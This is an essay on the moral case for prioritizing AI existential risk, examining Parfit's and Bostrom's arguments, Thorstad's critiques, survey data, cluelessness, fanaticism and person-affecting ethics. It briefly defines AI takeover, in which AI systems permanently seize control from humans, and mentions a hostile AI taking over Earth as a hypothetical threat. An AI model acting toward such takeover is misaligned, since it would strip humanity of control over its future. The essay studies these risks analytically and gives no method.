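# Is Reducing Existential Risk from AI the Right Moral Priority?

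## What is the case for making AI existential risk a priority?

An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Familiar examples are nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Many philosophers and computer scientists now include artificial intelligence because they worry that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and permanently lose control of them. Many people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent this, believe that lowering the risk is among the most important things anyone can do. That belief is partly a technical claim and partly a moral one about how bad the outcome would be and how preventing it compares with fighting malaria, reducing poverty and other uses of money and effort.

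In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres describe the academic study of existential risk as barely two decades old at the time. They trace its first phase to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology, and its second to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

### Risks, catastrophes and priorities

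The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It includes extinction as well as futures in which humanity survives but never develops very far, or develops advanced technology but permanently uses it poorly. Extinction risk is the narrower chance that every human dies. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) illustrates the difference with an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, after which most people live badly. Humanity survives in this case but loses most of what its future could have held.

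AI takeover means that AI systems permanently take control of the world from humans. A takeover could kill everyone or leave people alive with no say over what happens next. AI could also cause extinction without a takeover, for instance if somebody used it to design a pathogen.

The word "humanity" is ambiguous in this debate. Bostrom uses it for any intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Greaves likewise holds that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by intelligent and sentient machines need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Most people would call that replacement extinction. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen and still want opposite outcomes.

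Almost everyone agrees that lowering the chance of a global catastrophe is worth doing. Calling it a priority means that it should get the next unit of money, labour or political effort ahead of other good causes, and calling it the top priority means that it should come ahead of all of them. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) describe the standard longtermist case as being about the present marginal value of reducing a small set of risks. Such a claim could be true while few people work on the problem and become false once many do.

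People easily switch between these claims. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

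The best-known public endorsement of the cause is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, on 30 May 2023. It calls mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but does not call it the top priority. Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signatories at release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

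The sentence gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so people could sign it whether they care only about the eight billion people now alive or mainly about trillions of people not yet born. It is good evidence that some of the field's leading figures are concerned about the risk, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the signatories' moral views.

### From Parfit's two wars to Bostrom's supercluster

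The main moral argument is older than most of the worry about AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He considered each outcome worse than the one before and asked which of the two differences was greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

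Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. His reason was the future that would be lost if nobody survived. With eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion and the total war only 80 million more, but survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would take up less than a second.

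Parfit's argument assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people could rebuild civilisation. If they never could, his reasoning would make that war about as bad as one that killed everyone. This is why Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds could run on computers, the figure rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

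Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, someone who thinks that people ought to bring about as much well-being as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", even though speeding up technology might seem more important. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nothing anyone does today is likely to change the date when people settle them by more than some decades. Suppose the resources stay usable for one billion years. A delay of ten million years wastes one per cent of that time, while raising the chance of ever settling the galaxies by one percentage point gains, on average, one per cent of the whole. So reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same calculation, arriving ten years sooner is not worth even a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point of extra risk.

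He says his argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people also exist, and that it doesn't count for less because it comes later. He thinks the last two assumptions could be weakened somewhat without changing the result. He also says that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people would have to give speed much more weight, and he returned to that case in a 2026 paper.

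Parfit's and Bostrom's arguments apply to existential risk from any source. The case for prioritizing AI adds the factual claim that AI makes up a large part of the existential risk people now face. In 2013 Bostrom attributed most of the biggest risks to future technologies, including machine intelligence. The conclusion about safety and speed bears on AI unusually directly, because AI might end humanity but might also bring the best parts of its future sooner.

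### A worked example

People in this debate use expected value to compare a small change in an enormous risk with a smaller but certain good. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this rule it is better than saving one life for certain.

In an example with invented numbers, a donor can give $1 billion to health programmes and save 200,000 lives, or give it to AI safety and lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 10,000, say from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent. Eight billion people are alive today, so the gift to AI safety would save an expected 800,000 of them, four times as many as the gift to health programmes.

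That leaves out future people. Bostrom's most cautious estimate in 2013 was 10¹⁶ future lives, assuming that Earth alone supports a billion people at a time for a billion years and that each person lives about a century. One ten-thousandth of that is a trillion lives.

But the donor doesn't know that her money buys that much safety. It may lower the risk by only one in 100 million, the figure Bostrom used as an illustration.

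| Fall in the risk | Expected lives saved, present people only | Expected lives saved, with 10¹⁶ future people | Health programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 1 trillion | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | about 100 million | 200,000 |

With the larger effect, AI safety saves more people already born than the alternative does, so even a donor who gives no weight to future generations should choose it. It saves far fewer of them with the smaller effect, and is then the better choice only if future people are counted. On these numbers, AI safety breaks even for present people if it lowers the risk by one in 40,000.

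This matters for the whole dispute. If AI risk is large and fairly easy to lower, many of the moral disagreements about future people make little difference to what anyone should do. If it is small or stubborn, they decide the question. (The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations of this kind greatly overstate the value of the future they include.)

Four premises stand behind the column with the future people in it, and a critic can reject any of them.

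The case depends on future people counting in full. Almost everyone accepts a weak version of this, agreeing that it would be wrong to bury nuclear waste that will poison somebody in 500 years, even though the victim doesn't exist yet. Parfit's and Bostrom's arguments require the stronger claim that it is a loss if people who could have had good lives never exist.

The argument also requires the future to be good on balance. If it would contain more misery than happiness, the same multiplication gives a huge negative number, and survival would be worse than extinction. Bostrom says he is assuming little here, because people commonly suppose that even present lives are worth living. That is a fair point about typical human lives, but it is less reassuring about farmed animals or any new kinds of mind the future might contain.

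The case also depends on someone being able to lower the risk. Work that doesn't reduce the risk does no good, however much is at stake, and well-meant work might even increase the danger.

Finally, the effect has to last. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will also survive the rest of the next billion years. If a different catastrophe kills everyone 200 years later, the AI safety work will have extended humanity's survival by two centuries. That is still a great deal, but far less than the benefit shown in the table.

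To reach the conclusion, someone who grants all four premises must also accept that expected value is the right guide when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are vast. Many people who would take the 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives balk at a one in 100 million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives.

Bostrom's 2013 paper also collects reasons to make survival a priority that don't depend on adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks people owe some loyalty to the shared project of human history, with its sciences, arts and hopes for a juster society. Others might see a duty to hand on what earlier generations left. These reasons don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so it is much harder to conclude from them that survival comes before everything else. Bostrom accepts that the degree of priority may vary a good deal from one moral theory to another.

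### Going extinct and being extinct

Most of these disagreements are about what would make extinction bad. Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the later state in which there are no humans. Going extinct in a catastrophe would involve terror, pain and billions of early deaths, but being extinct involves no suffering because nobody is left to suffer. For someone who cares only about going extinct, a catastrophe that kills everyone is worse than one that kills almost everyone only to the extent that more people die. Parfit thinks it is far worse than the additional deaths alone would make it.

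Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, sort the possible positions into three families.

- Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only for the harm of dying out.
- Further-loss views hold that it is bad for that harm and also for what is lost afterwards, such as future happiness or the continued growth of the arts and sciences.
- Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Their supporters include philosophical pessimists, some radical environmentalists, and technologists who want intelligent machines to replace humans soon.

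A pro-extinctionist can still think that killing everyone would be terribly wrong, because the view that an empty world would be better does not justify any particular way of bringing it about.

Kellis and Torres illustrate the split between equivalence and further-loss views with two imaginary worlds. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. The two catastrophes are equally bad on an equivalence view, but the one in World B is far worse on a further-loss view. This is a cleaner test than Parfit's wars because the death tolls are equal and only extinction differs.

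Another test case involves no early deaths. Suppose everyone freely decides to have no children and humanity dies out within about a century. Equivalence theorists see nothing bad in that, but the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

Kellis and Torres infer that equivalence views give no reason to strongly prioritise avoiding extinction. That is right about extinction in itself, but these views can still give strong reason to prevent the deaths involved. An equivalence theorist who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people faces an expected 400 million deaths, and could well put AI ahead of most other causes on that ground alone. Kellis and Torres doubt that being extinct would be bad, but still think health professionals should give more attention to the likely horrors of dying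 out.

These families rest on rival theories about the value of adding people to the world. According to the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. According to the survey article *Population Ethics*, person-affecting views imply that people have no reason to add happy lives to the world, except as a means to something else. For example, one world might hold eight billion people, and a second might hold the same eight billion, no better or worse off, plus one billion extra people with good lives. The total view ranks the second world higher, but a person-affecting view doesn't, because nobody in the first world would be better off in the second.

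The total view is the best-known route to a further-loss position, and person-affecting views usually lead to an equivalence position. Neither link is strict, since somebody can reject the total view and still mourn the end of science or music. Greaves finds the implications of a person-affecting approach for extinction less clear than those of the total view. She also notes two separate grounds for doubting that extinction would be enormously bad: a very strong priority on reducing suffering, and the harm that humans do to other species.

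### Do most people agree with Parfit?

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They gave participants three outcomes to rank: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100 per cent. (They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable.) In the British group that saw the plain version, 83 per cent ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst. Participants who gave this ranking then said which difference was greater: the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Only those who chose the second agreed with Parfit.

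Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth was told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future better than today in every way. The researchers tested all the versions on 1,251 British and 855 American participants, and two of them on 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The following shares agreed with Parfit.

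| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction held up, including in every sample of people with no special commitment to the cause. The rise from the plain question to the one describing a very good future appeared in all three samples. The sterility result is less certain because the rise among Americans fell just short of statistical significance.

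Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. They suggest that more careful thought might bring people closer to Parfit's view, and report that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with him. Neglect of the long term is probably part of the explanation. But even when explicitly reminded that extinction would mean no future for humanity, half of the British participants and about three in five of the Americans still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths made the bigger difference. Neglect can't easily explain that result, and some of these participants may hold an equivalence view.

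The high figures for the very good future also need careful interpretation, because that version tells participants that the future will be long and wonderful, and the real argument has to establish both. The figures show that people's judgements depend on how good the future would be, a point many critics of the standard case would also make, but they are weaker evidence about whether people accept the total view. In a separate American sample of 183, 78 per cent called human extinction bad, but the average answer was close to the middle of the scale when researchers asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence.

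No later team seems to have rerun Parfit's comparison. Coleman and colleagues did the closest work, but they collected their data between July 2022 and March 2024, so opinion may have changed since. About two-thirds of their American participants and 70 per cent of their Chinese ones said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. The median American in one sample put its probability at 5 per cent, and said it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

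Coleman and colleagues then tried to shift these priorities. They first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not change the priority people gave to extinction over healthcare, education and other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not raise that priority either. The public's ranking therefore does not look like a miscalculation that people would correct once shown how. The public may still be wrong, but advocates can't count on the expected-value argument to persuade people who start with different priorities. ORI's *The End of the World*, a US project that began in May 2025, includes plans for nationally representative surveys and experiments on these attitudes.

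### The aim, the facts and the means

Someone who says AI existential risk should not be a priority may be objecting to any of three things, and each objection has different replies.

A person could accept the most pessimistic forecast about AI and still deny that preventing the catastrophe should come first. They might think that people who never exist lose nothing, that the future may hold too much suffering, or that duties to people in need today are stronger. Experiments with AI systems would not settle these moral questions.

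The factual dispute is over how likely the catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it. In 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent as typical for total existential risk this century. Coleman and colleagues cite a later survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate for extinction was 6 per cent. Both figures cover every cause, not just AI, and are uncertain because they rest on judgement. Someone who shares Parfit's values completely but puts the risk from AI at one in a billion can still give her money to malaria nets.

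People who agree on the aim and the facts can still disagree about the means. They may differ on whether to halt the development of advanced AI or continue it carefully, or on whether safety research inside AI companies lowers the risk or mainly helps those companies develop AI faster. These arguments can be bitter, and can look to outsiders like rejections of the whole cause.

Some premises are hard to classify as factual or moral. Whether safety gained this century would last is a question of fact, even though it is part of a moral argument. Whether the future will be good on balance depends partly on a forecast of what lives will be like and partly on a judgement about how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering.

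## Is the expected value of lowering the risk as large as claimed?

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, disputes two claims that seem to follow if future people count in full and their lives would be good: that even a small cut in extinction risk has astronomical value, and that the cut matters more the greater the danger. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but argues that neither claim follows, because humanity, if saved from one catastrophe, would remain exposed to all the later ones.

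### What one safe century is worth

Thorstad starts from a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. In it, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

A century adds its value only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

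v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk per century, r, is 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four times the value of one century. In this model, humanity has only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, although it could last a billion.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth this century's value plus the value of everything after it, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. Multiplying the two gives a gain of f × v, which does not depend on r.

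Removing all of this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v when r is 20 per cent, and from 49v to 50v when r is 2 per cent. The gain is v, the value of one century, in both cases, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but shortens the expected future in the same proportion. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, pessimism weakens the standard case. A cut of one point adds a hundredth of v/r, which is a tenth as much at 20 per cent as at 2 per cent.

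The model is crude, and Thorstad tries several changes that would favour the people he is criticising. One is to allow that later centuries might be better or more populous than this one. If value grows linearly (v, 2v, 3v and so on), cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 50v when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at once, the figures are 60.5v and about 75 million v. Growth can therefore make reducing the risk astronomically valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low.

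He also considers an act that lowers the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v. It is hard to think of anything people could do now that would still lower the risk a million years from now.

### When the danger passes

The gain is much larger if the risk soon falls. If this century's risk is still 20 per cent but the risk drops to 0.1 per cent per century from the next one onwards, getting through this century is worth 1,000v instead of 5v. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by 20 percentage points, so it now gains about 200v instead of v.

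According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is the best way to hold both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. For that to work, the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during the perils and 0.1 per cent afterwards, and let v be the value of one century of human existence. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v if the perils last two centuries, 2.8v if they last ten, and 0.1v if they last fifty. Similarly, someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend should put great effort into surviving it. If the same danger lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might do better to enjoy the days she had.

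The donor with $1 billion could save 200,000 lives through health programmes. The table shows the expected number of lives gained by giving to AI safety instead, for different levels of risk after this century, assuming that ten billion people live in each century.

| Later risk per century | Surviving this century is worth | Gift lowers this century's risk by 1 in 10,000 | Gift lowers it by 1 in 100 million |
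|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 5 million | 500 |
| 1% | 100v | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000v | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000v | 10 billion | 1 million |

If the gift has the larger effect, AI safety has a higher expected value than health programmes in every row. With the smaller effect, this is true only if the later risk is below about one in 2,000 per century. Thorstad's argument therefore most weakens the version of the case that relies on tiny reductions in risk. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

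### Will the risk fall?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the danger came from humanity gaining power faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. With greater unity, for example, a country with 5 per cent of the world's population might come to care about everyone. It would then have twenty times as many people to protect and might take the risk up to twenty times more seriously, which is a big change but not enough to cut the risk by a factor of hundreds.

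Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument that existential risk will eventually approach zero, which Thorstad considers one of the best. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible society moves labour and research into safety until the risk nearly disappears. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens think it comes from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The argument also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

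Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could presumably also reach Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, but Thorstad expects them to take millennia. Advanced AI might shorten that wait, but humanity would have to make the AI safe first.

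*High risk, low reward* mentions AI only in a footnote and sets it aside, which is a large omission for anyone deciding about AI in particular. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, might spot new pathogens, enforce treaties and help governments manage other dangers. Some of the risk from AI may also be temporary. If people have to get through the arrival of systems more capable than themselves only once, the danger could be very high during that transition and mostly disappear afterwards. The period of high risk would then be short, and AI safety would have an advantage over work on asteroids or pandemics, because success would lower the other risks too.

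Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the idea that risk passes once a transition is over, because the risk they brought remains decades after they arrived. The risk from AI could also persist if anyone can build a dangerous system in later years, or if systems that faithfully serve rival governments design new weapons for them. A single authority controlling the most powerful AI might prevent that, but it could also make a bad future permanent. It is hard to know whether good AI would bring the risk down to 0.1 per cent per century and keep it there.

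Defenders of the standard case can appeal to that uncertainty, since they don't need the time of perils to be likely. Someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expects 20 per cent risk in every century, should value removing this century's risk at about 21v (a tenth of 200v plus nine-tenths of v). That is about a tenth of the value under the optimistic hypothesis, but about 21 times the value under the pessimistic one. The expected value can therefore be large even if the true value is probably modest.

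The arithmetic is correct, but the argument originally required only that technology is dangerous and the future is long. It now also requires that humanity has a real chance of making itself almost perfectly safe, most likely through AI. Many people who accept the original premises have never considered this one, and some of them would reject it.

### Three alleged mistakes

In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) turns from the models to published estimates that he thinks are too high.

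The first mistake is to confuse cumulative risk with risk per period. Multiplying 10¹⁶ future lives by a one in 100 million cut in risk, as Bostrom does, works only if the cut applies to the risk of extinction at any time in the next billion years. But to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting those ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in each of them. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists estimate for this century. So a tiny cut in cumulative risk requires a huge cut in risk per century, and most of that would be up to people not yet born. Bostrom's multiplication does work if the later risk is close to zero, because surviving this century would then nearly guarantee surviving the rest. In that sense, the calculation again assumes a time of perils, but without stating it.

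High background risk also lowers the value of reducing any one risk. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would reduce biological risk by 1 per cent. On their most favourable figures, it would cost 12.5 cents per life-year, assuming that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also affects risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250, which is worse than the roughly $100 per life-year he takes as the benchmark for the best global health charities. With both changes, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's less favourable estimates rise to tens of thousands of dollars or more.

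The same calculation favours AI safety more if AI accounts for a large share of the risk. Suppose AI contributes 10 of the 20 percentage points, and $250 billion would again cut the risk from AI by 1 per cent for this century only. A life-year would then cost about $50. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows that background risk alone does not settle the comparison.

The last alleged mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have, as estimates of the future often do, even though birth rates have been falling for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, uses a figure of 50 quadrillion future people to illustrate the future. On the lower projection, there are about three or four future people for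 every person alive now, so counting them makes extinction a few times worse than counting only the living, rather than the millions of times worse that MacAskill's figure would imply.

A projection that assumes today's family habits will last for centuries deserves little confidence, as Thorstad partly concedes. Minds running on computers could also be copied, so their number would not depend on human birth rates. Thorstad points out that anyone who relies on this possibility may have to put the safety of digital populations ahead of that of human ones. The earlier reply also applies to this uncertainty. If an enormous future population has only a 1 per cent chance of existing, the expected number of lives is only a hundred times lower than if it were certain, which hardly matters when the largest published estimates run to 10⁵² lives.

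### Does acknowledging the danger make people act?

High risk can also weaken the motive to prevent extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares two reasons for people to be impatient, which are that they may die before a benefit arrives and that everyone may. Caring about their descendants partly offsets the first reason, because their children can still enjoy the benefit, but it doesn't offset the second, because extinction would kill their children too.

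For example, if the yearly chances of one's own death and of human extinction are both 1 per cent, a wholly selfish person gives a benefit 50 years away about 37 per cent of its full weight. Someone who cares as much about her descendants as about herself, in a family of constant size, gives it about 61 per cent. Without any extinction risk, she would give it full weight. So a higher perceived risk of extinction makes even the most devoted parent less willing to invest in the future, including in safety.

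This result is about ideal decision-makers in a model, and the two economists did not observe anyone becoming less patient. They also allow one important exception. The argument for impatience weakens if people believe that a measure will lower the risk, because they can then expect a longer future once they adopt it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the same two economists, calculates that a planner acting for everyone would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a very small long-run risk of extinction. The paradox therefore gives advocates a reason to show that a measure works, since frightening people may not be enough.

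### Can anyone tell which acts help?

All of these calculations assume that safety work lowers the risk. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know whether an act makes the far future better or worse, a problem they call cluelessness.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) starts with an easy case. If I stop to help an old woman across the road, I slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a different child that day as a result. Everything those children and their descendants do is then partly an effect of my stopping. These effects will almost certainly be larger than the benefit to the woman, and they won't cancel out. But I have no reason to think that stopping will produce a better set of descendants than walking on. Greaves argues that I should therefore treat it as equally likely that either choice produces the better set. The effects then make no difference to the expected value,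 and I should help the woman.

The hard cases are ones where there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and thinks it is a pressing problem for people who try to do as much good as possible. AI safety research looks like such a case. It might prevent a takeover, but it might also make AI products more reliable, bring in more investment and leave less time to prepare. These possibilities aren't mirror images, so a person can't just assume that they balance. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that even her easy cases are not safe.)

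Suppose the evidence permits any estimate of a donation to AI safety's effect, from lowering the risk by one in 10,000 to raising it by the same amount. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen considers a rule on which an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate. Under this rule, the donor may give or not, and a longer future doesn't settle the choice because it increases both the possible good and the possible harm. Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory gives proper weight to both the long term and the depth of this uncertainty and still supports the usual priorities.

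Longtermists have often treated extinction risk as an exception to the difficulty of predicting the far future, because we can see that preventing a known danger would leave people alive in the year 3000 without knowing what that year will be like. Thorstad replies that if earlier calculations overlooked three important factors, they probably overlooked others. Anthony DiGiovanni goes further and argues that the considerations people haven't thought of leave them with no justified verdict about which acts are better for everyone over all time. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which launched a 2026 essay contest on his argument, said there was still no definitive critique of it.

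Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, suggest that a donor set aside the effects she is clueless about and act on the rest. If she can tell that bed nets will help certain children, her ignorance of their effects in the year 3000 should not override that. They conclude that this favours causes with near-term benefits over longtermist ones. However, the approach can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. One version, which considers the effects on one person at a time, can also reject an option that turns out better in every possible state of the world. Impartial Partially (2026) defends that version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*.

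Even if bracketing is right, it doesn't automatically exclude AI safety. An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive now, and the donor may have a much better idea of how her gift affects that danger than of how it affects the next million years. But she would have to drop the astronomical numbers from her calculation.

### Should tiny probabilities of vast value decide?

Another worry about those numbers is fanaticism, which *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defines as the view that any guaranteed good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. On this view, you should give your wallet to a stranger who promises to create 10⁵⁰ happy lives in return, unless you are extraordinarily sure that he is lying. Most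 people take this example, known as Pascal's mugging, as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning.

Refusing to gamble on tiny chances of huge payoffs is harder than it looks. Suppose a person who is certain to save 1,000 lives can swap that for a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000. Each further swap cuts the remaining probability by 1 per cent and multiplies the number of lives by ten. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of saving anybody is less than one in a trillion. To avoid that outcome, the person must refuse one of the swaps, however large the prize. *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* explains that the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses an argument of this kind to show that anyone who rejects fanaticism must at some point be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

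One alternative is to ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a trillion. But a thousand donors who each lower a risk by slightly less than that would all count their gifts as worthless, even though together they lower it by almost one in a billion. Another is to cap the value an outcome can have, but then additional lives matter less and less as the total approaches the cap. Philosophers disagree about which option is the least bad.

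*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) argues that before acting on the possibility of an improbable disaster, people should be able to put bounds on its probability and stakes, and should look for other hypotheses with an equally large expected loss. This search matters because the story in a Pascal's mugging usually has countless rivals that are just as well supported, and some of them recommend the opposite action.

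Whether the case for AI safety is fanatical depends on where its small probabilities come from. One donor has a tiny chance of preventing extinction, but one voter also has a tiny chance of deciding a national election, and few people think voting is like paying Pascal's mugger. If the chance of catastrophe is around 5 per cent and a large joint effort could remove a noticeable part of it, contributing to that effort is not fanatical. The donor's reasoning would be fanatical if she preferred AI safety only because she gave a one in a billion chance to a future with 10⁵² people in it. She would then be relying on a hypothesis that is almost certainly false, and more donors would not make it more likely to be true.

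## What follows if only people alive today count?

If people who may never exist don't count, the argument can no longer rely on the astronomical number of future lives. On a person-affecting view, an AI catastrophe is bad because of what it does to people who are already here. Their deaths would still be an enormous loss, but they also stand to gain from advanced AI, and most of them will die within a few decades anyway. Bostrom (2026) works out the implications in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and reaches a conclusion far more favorable to taking risks than his earlier work on future generations.

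### Why someone would hold the view

The philosopher Jan Narveson made the best-known case for this view in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that utilitarians should want people to be happy, rather than wanting more happiness and treating people as containers for it. His slogan was that he was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If a couple could have a child with a good life and decide not to, it is hard to say whom they have wronged, because the child who might complain doesn't exist. If they have the child and neglect her, there is someone who can complain.

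Person-affecting views can also avoid an awkward result of the total view. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit of well-being each, have more well-being in total than ten billion people with a hundred units each. The total view therefore ranks the first world higher, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Someone who denies that adding people in itself makes the world better need not accept this conclusion.

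The main difficulty for person-affecting views also comes from Parfit. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Suppose a country uses up its resources, and 200 years later its people are much worse off than the people who would have lived under a careful policy. The worse-off people would never have been born under the careful policy, so if their lives are still worth living, the wasteful policy is worse for none of them. Most people still think it is the worse policy, and the non-identity problem is the challenge of explaining why.

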